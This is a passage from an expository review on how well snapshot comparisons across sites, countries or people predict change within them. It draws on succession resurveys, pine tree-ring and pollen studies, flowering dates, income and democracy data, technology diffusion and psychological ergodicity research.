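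There are only eight plots, and since about 40 years after the ice left, they have been too small to include all the species in the surrounding community. They are good evidence that sites can stay on different paths for a century, but weak evidence about how common each path is.

### Five tests with more varied results

Resurveys elsewhere have given the method more support. In *Dynamic and static views of succession*, Foster and Tilman (2000) compared surveys of 19 abandoned fields in Minnesota from 1983 and 1997. They tested whether differences between the fields in 1983 predicted the later changes within them. The 1983 differences accurately predicted many changes in the abundance of species but poorly predicted changes in species richness, the number of species present. Foster and Tilman concluded that chronosequences can reveal the basic pattern of succession.

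They also found that older fields changed more slowly. A newly abandoned field can go through much of its early development in fourteen years, but an old field may barely change in that time, so a prediction of little change was easy to get right for the old fields. A resurvey tests a chronosequence most strictly where the snapshot implies a large change within the follow-up period.

Harmon and Pabst (2015), in *Testing predictions of forest succession using long-term measurements*, used a much longer record from three 0.4-hectare plots in Oregon's Douglas fir forests. For a century, researchers had returned every 5 to 10 years to record the growth and death of tagged trees and the arrival of new ones. The measurements confirmed most of what chronosequences had suggested about the tree populations. The first generation of trees thinned out at a roughly constant proportional rate. Short-lived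 cherry and madrone disappeared, while Douglas fir persisted and still made up most of the living biomass after 154 years. Crowding became a less important cause of death, as predicted.

Tree sizes shifted toward a bell-shaped distribution, also as predicted, but the arrival of later species then added a second peak, a phase that earlier work had not usually described. The prediction that living biomass would accumulate more slowly as the forest aged was more clearly wrong, since biomass increased at a fairly constant rate for the whole century. Harmon and Pabst attribute that prediction to ecosystem theory, so the error may not have come only from misreading old and young forests.

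Rolo, Olivier and colleagues (2016) studied seven sites in South Africa where forest was regrowing after mining (*Validating space‐for‐time substitution in a new‐growth coastal dune forest*). The sites were between 1 and 24 years old in 2001, and the researchers surveyed them again in 2005 and 2010. Species richness rose with age, and the replacement of species slowed. The resurveys confirmed the snapshot's predictions for every recorded property except species composition. This was a favourable setting for space-for-time substitution, because the team selected sites with similar physical conditions and all had the same kind of starting point. Nine years of follow-up cannot show whether the sites will remain similar over a century.

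Myster and Malahy (2008), in *Is there a middle way between permanent plots and chronosequences?*, found a similar division in five former pastures in Puerto Rico. Total plant cover and species richness corresponded well to the age of the pasture, but species composition and abundance did not follow a single trajectory or converge. Succession slowed unevenly in most of the pastures and did not slow in one.

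The most recent of these tests, *Space-for-time substitution misleads projections of plant community and stand-structure development* (2024), covers 48 plots of 100 square metres in the subalpine forests of southern British Columbia. Some had lost their trees to logging, fire or wind, and 16 were reference plots in old forest. In the 2003 survey, the older clear-cuts were no closer in composition to old forest than clear-cuts 20 years younger, so the snapshot suggested that two decades brought no recovery. But when the author measured all 48 plots again in 2023, the logged plots had moved back toward the composition of old forest.

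The snapshot underestimated recovery here. The author points to changes in climate, available species and forest management, any of which could hide recovery if, for instance, the older clear-cuts had started in a worse state. Recovery was still slow. Several plants of the old forest floor were missing 50 years after logging, and the author estimates that composition will take 100 to 200 years to recover. That estimate extends far beyond the 20 years of observed change, so it also needs checking.

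### Do Walker's conditions separate the successes from the failures?

Walker and colleagues, who defend the method, agree that it misled researchers at Glacier Bay. They recommend it where succession is predictable and sites grow more alike over time. They expect it to work better where there are few species, where species replace one another quickly, and where disturbances are rare and mild. Where many species could colonise, different sites may end up with different ones by chance. A flood or a new invasive species can also change the course of succession at a site.

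They also expect plant cover, species richness, vegetation structure and the build-up of organic matter in soil to follow age fairly regularly, but they don't expect the same of the identity and abundance of species.

| Test | Sites and follow-up | Held | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buma and colleagues | 8 plots in Alaska, 100 years | A shared trend in diversity indices | A single sequence of dominant plants; convergence in soil depth |
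| Foster and Tilman | 19 fields in Minnesota, 14 years | Many changes in species abundance | Changes in species richness |
| Harmon and Pabst | 3 forest plots in Oregon, 100 years | Loss of short-lived trees; continued dominance of Douglas fir | Slowing growth of biomass |
| Rolo and colleagues | 7 dune forest sites in South Africa, 9 years | Richness, turnover and functional diversity | Species composition |
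| Myster and Malahy | 5 pastures in Puerto Rico | Richness and plant cover in line with age | A single path for composition and abundance |
| *Space-for-time substitution misleads projections* | 48 forest plots in Canada, 20 years | Displacement from old-forest composition after logging | Absence of recovery |

The results from South Africa and Puerto Rico fit Walker and colleagues' list of which properties to trust. In Minnesota the pattern was reversed, with abundance predictable and richness unpredictable. In Oregon, predictions about the species held, but a prediction about total biomass failed. The list is therefore a reasonable first guess, but a researcher at a new site cannot rely on it.

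Low diversity does not make the method reliable either. Glacier Bay has few plant species, and people have hardly disturbed Cooper's plots, yet the dominant plants in those plots followed different paths. Buma and colleagues present this as evidence against the expectation that chronosequences predict composition well in simple communities. The Canadian forest result is more consistent with Walker and colleagues' conditions, because they warn against using the method where vegetation changes slowly and management disturbs it.

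Several of these conditions are hard to check in practice because they concern the trajectories themselves. To know that sites are converging, a researcher needs the information about their past or future that the chronosequence was supposed to replace. The independent evidence that Walker and colleagues require keeps the argument from being completely circular. Tree rings, old photographs, pollen or earlier measurements of the same plots may cover only a few sites or part of the period, but they can show whether an older site ever resembled a younger one.

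Glacier Bay shows why this evidence must cover each link in the sequence. According to Walker and colleagues, permanent plots had confirmed the early stages, but the link from alder to spruce had much less support. The account failed at that link. Walker and colleagues also argue that the order of plants in the first two centuries matters little for soil changes over thousands of years, provided the sites eventually converge on spruce forest. They consider this convergence likely, though nobody has observed it directly. Cooper's willow plots, on land at most 137 years old in 2016, don't show whether it will happen.

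Resurveys cannot help with very slow processes. On the Cooloola dunes in eastern Australia, forest biomass and soil nutrients appear to have built up for about 250,000 years and then declined for another 350,000. Walker and colleagues consider chronosequences usually the only tool available for such long timescales. On a similar sequence in Hawaii, researchers have also run fertiliser experiments, which show how the roles of nitrogen and phosphorus in limiting plant growth differ between young and old soils. These experiments can confirm what limits plants at each site today, but they cannot show that the old site once worked like the young one, and both the climate and the supply of dust from Asia changed during Hawaii's history.

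Researchers still use the method widely, and the quality of their checks varies. *Divergent community assembly processes and multifunctionality contributions* compares soil bacteria in Chinese desert plots that have had up to 53 years to recover. It reports that bacterial communities differed more between plots with a larger age gap, but not between plots that were farther apart. Distance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the differences, but the decade in which recovery began could still be one. *Total soil nutrients drive the enhancement of ecosystem multifunctionality* compares four stages of forest, with three plots in each. Foresters had created the later, mixed stages by cutting birch forest and replanting, so a young birch plot will follow the same path only if someone cuts and replants it.

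### Why some properties are easier to predict

Plant cover can rise along the same curve even when different species provide it. Willow, alder and spruce all add cover as they grow on bare ground, so total cover doesn't depend much on which happens to arrive first. But the first arrival can determine which species dominates for the next hundred years. Ecologists call this a priority effect, an advantage that early arrivals keep over later ones.

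Cooper's plots illustrate this with a measure of diversity, the probability that two randomly chosen plants belong to different species. For shares p₁, p₂ and so on of the plants in a large community, this is

probability of different species = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

If two species each make up half of the plants, the probability that two randomly chosen plants belong to different species is 0.5. If either species makes up 90%, the probability falls to 0.18. Buma and colleagues found that this probability declined fairly consistently as the plots aged, even though different species came to dominate them. Species richness rose over the same century because new but rare species arrived. A prediction that "diversity" will increase could therefore be right for richness and wrong for this probability.

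An overall property loses this advantage when it depends on which species is present. Alder and willow thickets, for example, can provide the same plant cover but leave quite different soils. After a century, soil depth in Cooper's plots ranged from 6.7 to 19.4 cm, although Walker and colleagues had expected soil properties to converge. The deepest soil was under the spruce, and erosion may have thinned the shallowest. Nitrogen increased with the age of the plots, but it was lower in the two that willow still dominated most completely, which had no alder nearby.

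Species composition can be predictable when the important species are long-lived and already present. This probably made prediction easier in Oregon, where Douglas fir dominated the plots throughout. The prediction that it would persist did not depend on seeds arriving from elsewhere, whereas almost every step of the sequence at Glacier Bay required new species to arrive.

Some predictions also hold up because they are general. Bare ground has no plant cover to lose, so a prediction that cover will increase is safe in most places where plants can grow. It is harder to predict from a snapshot how fast cover will increase or when it will level off. The Oregon forest gained biomass as expected, but the expected slowdown did not occur.

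Variation from year to year also affects some properties more than others. Bond-Lamberty, Wang and Gower (2009), in *The plural of anecdote is not data*, examined this for the carbon that forests in northern Manitoba take up and release. In boreal tree-ring data, the rate at which forests stored carbon varied more between years than between sites, once the researchers had allowed for age and drainage. For the carbon that soils release, studies around the world found about as much variation between places as between years. Measuring more sites in the same year therefore does little to improve estimates of a property that varies with the weather. Bond-Lamberty and colleagues conclude that chronosequences with only one site at each age provide "anecdotes, not data".

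### How far a single resurvey can be trusted

Two visits to a site can give a false impression of its long-term trend. Chytrý, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust vegetation resurveys?*, tested this with permanent plots in European grasslands, most of which researchers had measured every year. They picked pairs of surveys from each record, as if someone had visited only twice, and compared the change between them with the trend in the full record. A single resurvey reliably reflected the long-term trend in turnover, the replacement of some species by others, but was less reliable for trends in species richness.

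A simple calculation shows why two visits can mislead. Suppose the number of species in a plot fluctuates around a straight trend with a standard deviation of s, independently each time. If the visits are T years apart, the standard error of the estimated yearly trend is

standard error = √2 · s / T

In a hypothetical plot where s is 3 species and T is 14 years, the difference between the two visits has a standard error of about 4.2 species. If the plot really gains two species over that period, and the fluctuations follow a bell curve, it has about a one-in-three chance of appearing to lose species.

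More visits or a longer monitoring period makes the estimated trend more precise. With 15 yearly visits over the same 14 years, the standard error of the trend falls from 0.30 to 0.18 species per year. With two visits 28 years apart, it falls to 0.15, as long as the trend stays straight. This agrees with Chytrý and colleagues' finding that accuracy improves with both the number of resurveys and the length of monitoring. However, ecologists who visit only twice will miss a rise and fall in between.

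Averaging over 19 such plots also reduces the standard error of the average change from 4.2 species to about 1, but only if the plots fluctuate independently. A dry summer in the second survey year could lower richness in every field at once, and surveying more fields would not correct for that.

Turnover may be easier to detect because gains and losses both count toward it. A plot that loses eight species and gains nine has changed a lot, but its richness has risen by only one. Also, many grassland plants are perennials, which do not disappear after one bad season. Chytrý and colleagues caution that their result may apply only to such grasslands. Where short-lived plants come and go each year, a single resurvey may not measure turnover reliably either.

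Foster and Tilman's Minnesota snapshot failed to predict the changes in richness between two survey years, but those changes may have been partly due to the particular years surveyed. Some of the chronosequence's apparent failure could therefore come from testing it against only two years. The Canadian result also comes from two surveys, but a single resurvey should be more informative there because the study measured composition in a forest of long-lived plants.

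*Observer and relocation errors matter in resurveys of historical vegetation plots* (Verheyen, Bažány and colleagues, 2018) discusses two further sources of error in resurveys of old plots. If the second botanist recognises a species that the first overlooked, the species looks like a new arrival. If the second team measures a patch a few metres from the original, differences between the patches look like change over time. Buma and colleagues largely avoided the second error because iron rods let them find the exact corners of most of Cooper's plots.

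Repeated visits can also change a site. Cooper and his student Donald Lawrence both warned that researchers might carry seeds into the plots. The plot they visited most often is far from natural seed sources, yet it has unusually many species.

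## Do differences between places predict how one place will change?

Many forecasts rely on how two variables are related in a snapshot, without arranging units by stage. If pines grow faster in warm places than in cool ones, a forecaster may expect the pines in a cool place to grow faster when its climate warms. Political scientists reason similarly when they expect poor countries to become more democratic as they get richer, because rich countries are more democratic today.

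Lasting differences between units can distort such a slope, as they did for the three invented firms. Some are slow responses to the variable being studied, so other units may eventually develop them too. Others have a separate cause, so changing that variable will not reproduce them elsewhere.

### Slow adjustment and fixed differences

Suppose petrol costs one euro more per litre in one country than in its neighbour, and drivers in the expensive country use 30 litres less a month. The neighbour then raises its price by one euro for good. In this invented example, its drivers save 5 litres at once by skipping trips, and another 15 over the next two decades as they buy smaller cars and move closer to work. They never save the last 10, because the expensive country has compact old cities that date from long before anyone drove. In symbols,

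slope between units = b + s + d

where b is the immediate response (−5), s is the slow adjustment (−15) and d comes from fixed differences (−10).

A study of the neighbour's year-to-year price changes would find only the 5 litres, while one that followed the neighbour for decades after the price rise would find 20. The snapshot gives 30, which is too high at any horizon, and it doesn't show how the total divides. It would predict the distant future correctly if d were zero, but next year only if s and d were both zero or cancelled each other out.

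The immediate response and the slow adjustment can also have opposite signs. If b = −1, s = +3 and d = 0, an increase in one variable would lower the other at first but eventually raise it.

### Pines in warm places and warm years

In ponderosa pines, the two slopes can be far apart. Perret, Evans and Sax (2023), in *A species’ response to spatial climatic variation does not predict its response to climate change*, measured the growth rings of 339 trees at 23 sites across the western United States. Tree-ring researchers often choose trees they expect to be sensitive to the weather. Perret and colleagues instead sampled all suitable trees within a plot wherever the terrain allowed, so their results are less likely to exaggerate that sensitivity.

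Temperatures at the sites were fairly stable until about 1982 and then began to rise. Perret and colleagues fitted a model to growth between 1900 and 1982. One part of the model described how average growth differed between sites with different climates, and another described how growth at a site varied with each year's weather. They used each part separately to predict growth from 1982 to 2015.

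Trees grew faster in warmer places but slower in warmer years, so the differences between places predicted that warming would increase growth, while the differences between years predicted a decrease. The observed growth matched the prediction from years well, and the prediction from places had the wrong sign. The prediction from places was also worse where the climate had changed more. At sites that had warmed by more than about 0.5 °C, it was negatively correlated with the growth that followed.

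Trees grew faster both in wetter places and in wetter years, although the two effects differed in strength. Comparing the same trees across places was thus misleading about temperature but roughly correct about the direction of rain's effect, so one successful test does not validate a set of sites for every question.

Slow adjustment could explain the result for temperature. In *Scientists may be using a flawed strategy to predict* (2023), a University of Arizona news release, Evans describes patterns across places as the end point of a long period in which species evolved, dispersed and sorted themselves across the landscape. Pines at a warm site may descend from many generations that did well in the heat, whereas a pine at a cool site must cope with new heat using the genes it already has. Fixed differences between sites could also contribute, because warm sites may have different soils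 or less competition from other plants.

This is a stronger test than a comparison of slopes because it shows which slope predicts the effects of sustained warming. But it covers only 33 years of growth, and ponderosa pines live for 100 to 1,000 years. Perret and colleagues also projected growth to 2100 under a high-emissions scenario. Projections based on differences between places showed growth increasing by up to 300%, while those based on differences between years showed it declining in most populations. Nobody can check either forecast yet. Perret and colleagues warn that even the forecast of declines may be too optimistic, because trees may react more strongly to conditions they haven't experienced before.

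### Plant communities over thousands of years

If slow adjustment accounts for much of the gap, forecasts based on differences between places should be more accurate over periods long enough for plants to migrate and evolve. Blois, Williams and colleagues tested such forecasts in *Space can substitute for time in predicting climate-change effects on biodiversity* (2013), using fossil pollen from lake sediments across eastern North America covering the past 21,000 years. They compared plant communities at different places and, separately, at different times. If climate affects communities the same way across space and time, a model fitted to the differences between places should also predict the changes over time.

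Predictions based on differences between places were about 72% as accurate as those based on changes over time, which is still useful where no long record exists. Williams told UW–Madison that the assumption works well "at these spatial and temporal scales".

The method did poorly for the Holocene, the warm period that began about 11,700 years ago. The climate varied far less over time in that period than it did across the region, and Blois and colleagues had to select subsets of the data in which the two ranges matched. A model fitted to large climatic differences between places is probably of little use when the climate barely changes and other influences on vegetation dominate.

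The pollen and pine results are compatible because the two studies predicted different things. Blois and colleagues predicted turnover, which is how much two communities differ in composition. Turnover can be high whether a given species has become more or less common, so their test could miss an error in the predicted direction of change, like the one in the pine study. A plant community can also adjust to warming as new species replace old ones, but a pine tree cannot move.

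Fast and slow responses can also occur at the same time. *Decomposing the spatial and temporal effects of climate on bird populations* separates the effects of climate differences between places from those of changes over time for 39 species of mountain birds in northern Europe, using counts along 1,756 survey routes from 1996 to 2018. It reports that the directions of these effects differed both between species and within the same species, so a single slope could not have represented both kinds of response.

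### Flowers that respond within a season

A plant can flower earlier in the same year that its site is warmer, so slow adjustment matters less. Silva-Cala, Rauschkolb and colleagues (2026), in *Phenological responses to temperature are similar across spatial and temporal gradients*, compared the flowering dates of 23 species of herbs and dwarf shrubs at 7,341 European sites between 1950 and 2022. Flowering came 7.08 days earlier per degree Celsius across sites in the same year, and 8.95 days earlier per degree across years at the same site. A forecast based only on differences between sites would get the direction right but underestimate the effect of one degree by about two days.

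Silva-Cala and colleagues call the responses 67% similar. They compared the distribution of slopes across sites, with one slope for each year, to the distribution of slopes over time, with one slope for each site. The figure does not measure how well one kind of slope predicts the other, as the results for individual species show. In the table, negative numbers mean earlier flowering.

| Species | Similarity | Days per °C across sites | Days per °C over years |
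|---|---|---|---|
| Wood anemone | 93% | −6.88 | −7.61 |
| Snowdrop | 89% | −14.60 | −13.40 |
| Heather | 87% | +5.66 | −2.50 |
| Winter aconite | 79% | −4.66 | −23.36 |
| Sweet violet | 57% | +5.07 | −1.46 |

Heather has a similarity score of 87%, but on average it flowered later at warmer sites and earlier in warmer years. For winter aconite, the average slope over years was five times the slope across sites. A forecast based on differences between sites can therefore have the wrong sign or size even when the similarity score is high.

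The model also makes the two kinds of slope harder to tell apart. Ideally, each site would have its own baseline flowering date, but a model with separate baselines failed to converge, so Silva-Cala and colleagues gave all sites the same date at the average temperature, about day 124 of the year. At a site 2 °C warmer than average, plants might flower on day 110 every year. The flowering date there would not have changed, but a line from the common baseline to that site would fall by 14 days over 2 °C, a slope of −7 days per degree. The slopes over years can thus include lasting differences between sites, and some of the agreement may come from the model.

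Even when the two slopes are equal, they can give a poor forecast if something besides temperature is changing. Flowering was on average 26 days earlier in 1986–2022 than in 1950–1985, but the average temperature rose by only 0.85 °C, which by the slopes accounts for 6 to 8 of those days. Silva-Cala and colleagues conclude that warming alone may not explain the advance. A change in the mix of observations could also contribute, since the number of sites in this comparison fell from 6,197 to 4,543.

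### Do poor countries follow rich ones?

Modernization theory holds that economic development makes countries democratic. This is a claim about change within each country, but much of its support comes from comparisons between countries. In *Income and Democracy*, Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008) tested the claim both between and within countries. They used democracy scores from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most democratic, and measured income as the logarithm of GDP per person.

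| Comparison | Countries | Slope | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between countries, 1990s | 147 | 0.181 | 0.019 |
| Changes within countries, 1970–1995 | 102 | 0.032 | 0.058 |
| Changes within countries, 1900–2000 | 37 | 0.035 | 0.049 |

In the 1990s, a country with twice the income of another scored about 0.13 higher on democracy, on average. But over either 25 or 100 years, countries whose incomes grew faster did not move noticeably further toward democracy than those whose incomes grew slowly.

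Acemoglu and colleagues also analysed 150 countries at five-year intervals from 1960 to 2000. In a pooled model of democracy, the coefficient on income was 0.072. It fell to 0.010 when they added country fixed effects, which give each country its own baseline. The pooled model uses differences between countries, such as the United States being both richer and more democratic than Colombia. Adding fixed effects tests whether Colombia becomes more democratic, relative to the worldwide trend, as it grows richer.

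The smaller coefficient has a standard error of 0.035, so a range of two standard errors reaches 0.080 and just includes the pooled figure, which means this comparison alone cannot rule out the original effect. The evidence against that effect is stronger when the model leaves out each country's previous democracy score. The coefficient then falls from 0.233 to 0.054, with a standard error of 0.046, and the range ends well below 0.233.

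Acemoglu and colleagues trace the pattern across countries to the past 500 years. In 1500, most societies had similar incomes and none had the institutions of a modern democracy. Those that later grew faster also became more democratic. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that events such as colonisation set countries on different paths, which shaped both their wealth and their politics. Among former European colonies, the 500-year association disappears when the researchers account for the density of the indigenous population in 1500, the date of independence and early limits on the power of rulers. This fits their explanation but does not prove it, because prosperity could also lead to democracy partly through early limits on rulers.

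Other economists dispute the result. *Income and Democracy. A Comment on Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson, and Yared (2008)* argues that the method was bound to make the effect of income insignificant, and that a small change to the method reveals a strong effect. Fixed effects do discard the large, stable differences in income between countries, so errors in the income data make up a larger share of the remaining variation and can pull the slope toward zero. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their comparisons over 25 and 100 years are less exposed to it because real changes in income have more time to become large relative to the errors.

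Cervellati, Jung and colleagues (2012) raise a different objection in *Income, Democracy, and Critical Junctures*. They allow the effect of income on democracy to vary and find significant effects that differ between former colonies and other countries, and among the former colonies themselves. An average slope near zero may therefore hide real effects in many countries, because opposite effects can cancel out, as the schoolchildren's responses can.

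### Technologies that arrive everywhere but spread unevenly

A country can follow another in one respect and fall further behind in a second. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, studied 25 major technologies from the past two centuries in 139 countries. They describe the spread of each technology with a curve of the same shape in every country. The curve starts later in some countries and lies lower in others. In simplified form,

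use in a country at time t = f(t − D) + I

where f is the shared curve, D is the delay before the technology arrives and I is the intensity with which the country uses it. Use and intensity are in logarithms.

If countries differed only in how late technologies arrived, a latecomer would repeat the leader's path D years later, and the leader's current state would show the latecomer's future. But a country that uses technologies less intensively stays below the leader's path for as long as its intensity stays low. On average, technologies arrived after 42 years, and non-Western countries used them at 47% of the Western intensity.

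Suppose one country has 47 telephones for every 100 in another of the same size. It may have adopted the telephone recently and still be catching up, or it may have had the telephone for generations and use it about half as much. A single snapshot can't distinguish these cases because the count is the same in both. Comin and Mestieri tell them apart by the shape of the curve over time, because growth in use slows most visibly in the period after a technology arrives.

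Adoption delays have become more similar across countries, but the gap in how intensively countries use technologies has widened. Comin (2016) points out that mobile phones and the internet reached rich and poor countries within very few years. An early arrival is therefore weak evidence that a country will use a technology as much as the leaders do. Average income in Western countries rose from 1.9 times that in other countries in 1820 to 7.2 times in 2000. In Comin and Mestieri's model, the way technologies spread accounts for about three quarters of this widening.

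These estimates depend on countries sharing a curve. When Comin and Mestieri let the curve's bend differ between countries, the data were compatible with a common bend for 94% of country-technology pairs. This is reassuring, although a short or noisy record is compatible with many shapes. A low intensity is also not necessarily permanent, because it depends on how many producers use a technology and how much each one uses, and a government could influence both through taxes or by removing barriers.

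### Pooling countries to predict financial crises

Financial crises are too rare for most countries to learn much from their own records, so economists often pool many countries in one warning model. The simplest pooled model assumes that a given change in foreign debt, for example, has the same effect on crisis risk everywhere. In *A cautious Note on the Use of Panel Models to Predict Financial Crises* (2008), van den Berg, Candelon and Urbain question whether the same factors cause crises in every country and propose sorting countries into clusters before estimating a model.

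In five of ten hypothetical countries, crises follow rapid foreign borrowing, and in the other five they follow a boom in domestic credit. A model fitted to all ten together would give some weight to both signals in every country. It would understate the risk from foreign borrowing in the first five and raise false alarms about it in the rest. Fitting a separate model for each group would avoid this, but each model would be based on only half as many crises.

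Clusters also have to separate units by the differences that matter, and a grouping that looks natural may not do so. Perret and colleagues allowed for differences between the Pacific and interior varieties of ponderosa pine, but the effect of warm places still contradicted the effect of warm years.

### Can both slopes be right?

A defender of comparisons between units can reply that short records show only short-run responses. Drivers need years to replace their cars, and institutions may need generations to respond to wealth. On this view, the slope within units describes how a unit will change in the near future, and the slope between units describes how it will change in the long run.

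The reply is plausible for plants. Warm years can slow the growth of the pines now at a site even if better-adapted pines eventually replace them, and the pollen study found that comparisons between places predict change moderately well over thousands of years. But Perret and colleagues doubt that evolution or migration can change the outlook much by 2100, because trees reproduce slowly and already spread too slowly to keep up with the changing climate. A population may also die out before it adapts, and the slope across today's sites doesn't capture that risk because it comes from populations that survived.

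For income and democracy, the reply faces a difficulty, because the pooled model itself implies how fast democracy adjusts. With the Polity score, one of the two measures that Acemoglu and colleagues use, about 75% of a difference in democracy persists from one five-year period to the next. The coefficient on income is 0.053, so the effect of a lasting rise in income builds up to

eventual effect = 0.053 / (1 − 0.749) ≈ 0.21

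Half of this should appear within about 12 years. If income rose steadily for a century, democracy should have changed by about 0.17 for each unit of log income by the end. Acemoglu and colleagues found a slope of 0.035 for 1900–2000, and adding two standard errors raises it to only 0.13.

A long-run effect could still exist, as Acemoglu and colleagues concede, but it would have to work more slowly than the pooled model implies. The hundred-year comparison covers only 37 countries, so the evidence against such an effect is not conclusive. However, anyone who claims a long-run effect should state how long it takes. Otherwise no finite record could count against the claim, and a forecaster would not know when to expect the change.

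### What separates the successes from the failures

The review *Unravelling insect declines* finds mixed evidence for space-for-time substitution, and the results in this section are also mixed. One of the clearer successes is *Space-for-Time Substitution Works in Everglades Ecological Forecasting Models* (Banet and Trexler, 2013), which predicted how Florida populations of a small fish, the bluefin killifish, respond when their habitat dries out. Models based on different sites did about as well as models based on different times, and sometimes better.

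After comparing their result with other studies, Banet and Trexler suggest that the method works best where organisms respond quickly, sites have similar species, and organisms can move easily between sites. Organisms that respond quickly have mostly finished adjusting when researchers take the snapshot. Similar and well-connected sites are less likely to have lasting differences that distort the slope. Flowering dates respond quickly, which may explain why their average slopes were fairly close even though those of some species were not.

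The pines do not meet these conditions, because they adapt over generations and cannot move. Countries are connected in a sense, because they can copy one another's technologies and laws, but their histories may have shaped both variables being compared. Adding more countries would make the estimated slope between the variables more precise, but it would not remove the influence of history.

The forecast also has to match the kind of difference in the snapshot. Long-standing climate differences between sites are better for predicting where vegetation will settle over millennia than how trees will grow in the next thirty years. For a short-term forecast, past fluctuations at the same site may be a better guide, even if they are small.

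Banet and Trexler also found that their models worked best within the range of conditions in the original data. Staying within that range is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee a correct forecast. Ponderosa pines already grow in places with average temperatures from 2 to 17 °C, a far wider range than a few decades of warming would cover at any one site, and the forecast from those places still had the wrong sign.

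## How well do group patterns describe individual people?

Ecologists and economists may wait decades to compare differences between units with changes within one unit, but psychologists can do it in a month. This is because moods and heart rates change within hours, and a phone can prompt the same person for a rating several times a day.

### Molenaar's argument

A typical psychological study measures many people once or a few times and calculates which variables are correlated across them. If anxious people in the sample tend to sleep badly, a psychologist may conclude that a person sleeps worse when more anxious. In *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science* (2004), Molenaar used mathematical theorems to argue that this step assumes ergodicity. People differ from one another, and they learn, age and fall ill, so he considered the homogeneity and stationarity that ergodicity requires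 extremely unlikely to hold in psychology.

Molenaar concluded that psychology was incomplete rather than wrong. Hamaker and Schuurman quote him: "What is lacking is the scientific study of the individual". Molenaar proposed collecting long records of single people and analysing each one separately. Borsboom and Haslbeck, in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, describe psychology as having two traditions, one studying how a person functions and the other how people differ. The two often use similar statistical models, but results from one rarely apply to the other.

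The theorems show that group patterns need not match individual ones, but not how much the two differ. A correlation of 0.50 across people and 0.48 within them would violate ergodicity, but the difference would be too small to mislead anyone.

### Six samples measured at both levels

*Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, 2018) measured the mismatch between group and individual patterns in six existing datasets. In the first, 43 people with an anxiety disorder or depression and 35 healthy people rated their feelings on their phones four times a day for 30 days. The second contained measurements of 69 people's heart rate and how much it varied with their breathing. The other four covered positive and negative mood in people with personality disorders, patients in a depression trial, participants in a mindfulness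 trial and members of the Dutch public.

Each dataset is a table with a row for each occasion and a column for each person, so each row is a snapshot. In the first sample, the individual records averaged 130 ratings. Fisher and colleagues drew 78 ratings at random from each person and combined them into 78 snapshots of 78 people, which they compared with the 78 individual records. Matching the numbers matters because estimates from fewer data scatter more, which could look like a real difference between the group and individual levels. Matching the Dutch sample would have meant discarding most of it, so they compared 535 individual records with 85 snapshots of 58 people.

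The averages at the two levels were statistically indistinguishable for 14 of the 15 variables and typically differed by about 3%. This agreement is weak evidence of ergodicity, because the overall average of a complete table is the same whether one averages the rows or the columns first. One person could average 5 on depressed mood and another 60, and the two overall averages would still agree.

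Correlations are a more informative test. The average correlation between depressed mood and worry was 0.71 across people, but 0.40 within a person over time. Individual values ranged from −0.11 to 0.89, so some people worried much more when they felt depressed, while for others the two were unrelated. The table gives all nine comparisons, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Variables | Within a person | Across people |
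|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood and loss of pleasure | 0.47 (0.23) | 0.75 (0.07) |
| Depressed mood and worry | 0.40 (0.22) | 0.71 (0.08) |
| Fear and avoidance | 0.23 (0.23) | 0.46 (0.11) |
| Heart rate and its variation with breathing | −0.35 (0.22) | −0.39 (0.08) |
| Positive and negative mood, personality disorders | 0.05 (0.23) | 0.01 (0.09) |
| Positive and negative mood, depression trial | −0.33 (0.28) | −0.26 (0.07) |
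| Positive and negative mood, mindfulness trial | −0.58 (0.21) | −0.50 (0.09) |
| Calmer moods, Dutch public | −0.46 (0.21) | −0.66 (0.07) |
| More aroused moods, Dutch public | −0.39 (0.22) | −0.43 (0.08) |

The average correlations differ by less than 0.1 in five of the nine rows, but Fisher and colleagues count only four rows as agreeing. For the heart measures, the within-person correlation shrank to −0.18 once they removed the influence of earlier measurements on later ones.

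The standard deviation of the correlations was two to four times as large across people as across snapshots, and 2.8 times as large on average. Fisher and colleagues sometimes call this a difference in variance, but the ratio is between standard deviations. Each snapshot pools the same people, so the correlation hardly changes between snapshots. That stability doesn't show how similar the people are, so a psychologist who keeps finding a correlation near 0.7 may mistake it for a law that holds in everyone.

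Short records don't explain the variation between people. A correlation r from n independent observations has a standard error of roughly

standard error = (1 − r²) / √n

For r = 0.40 and n = 130, sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.07, far below the observed 0.22. Successive ratings are not independent, which makes the true sampling error larger, but the standard deviation was still 0.21 after Fisher and colleagues removed that dependence.

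They warn that this difference can make predictions about individuals unreliable. On a bell curve, 99.7% of values fall within three standard deviations of the average. If individual correlations have the same average as the snapshots but three times the standard deviation, the snapshot range covers only 68% of people. It covers even fewer if the averages differ. For depressed mood and worry, the snapshots give a range of 0.47 to 0.95. Individual correlations average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.22, so only about 37% of people would fall inside that range.

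Fisher and colleagues also report that the scores themselves varied 3.8 to 13.2 times as much within individuals as across them. This result deserves less weight. For depressed mood, the reported standard deviation across people is 2.8 points on a 100-point scale, which is implausibly small for a group that includes both patients and healthy people. If people's scores had a standard deviation of 22 points, the average of 78 scores would have a standard deviation of about 22/√78, or 2.5 points. The reported 2.8 points is therefore probably how much the group's average varied between snapshots, rather than how much people differed.

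### How lasting differences enter a correlation

The mixture of patients and healthy people may also explain why the first three correlations are higher across people than within them. Some participants were probably both more depressed and more worried than others for the whole month. Hamaker (2024), in *The Curious Case of the Cross-Sectional Correlation*, shows that a correlation in a snapshot is a weighted sum of a correlation between people's lasting levels and a correlation within people. If kₓ and kᵧ are the shares of each variable's variance that come from lasting differences, then

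r in the snapshot = √(kₓkᵧ) · r between lasting levels + √((1 − kₓ)(1 − kᵧ)) · r within people

Suppose lasting differences between people account for 70% of the variance in both depressed mood and worry. If the within-person correlation is 0.40, a correlation of about 0.84 between people's lasting levels of the two would produce the observed correlation of 0.71.

The weights need not add up to one. If lasting differences make up 90% of the variation in one variable and 10% in another, both weights are 0.3. A correlation of 0.5 both between people's lasting levels and between changes within people would then appear as only 0.3 in a snapshot. A snapshot can therefore give the wrong figure for both.

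### What carries over without ergodicity

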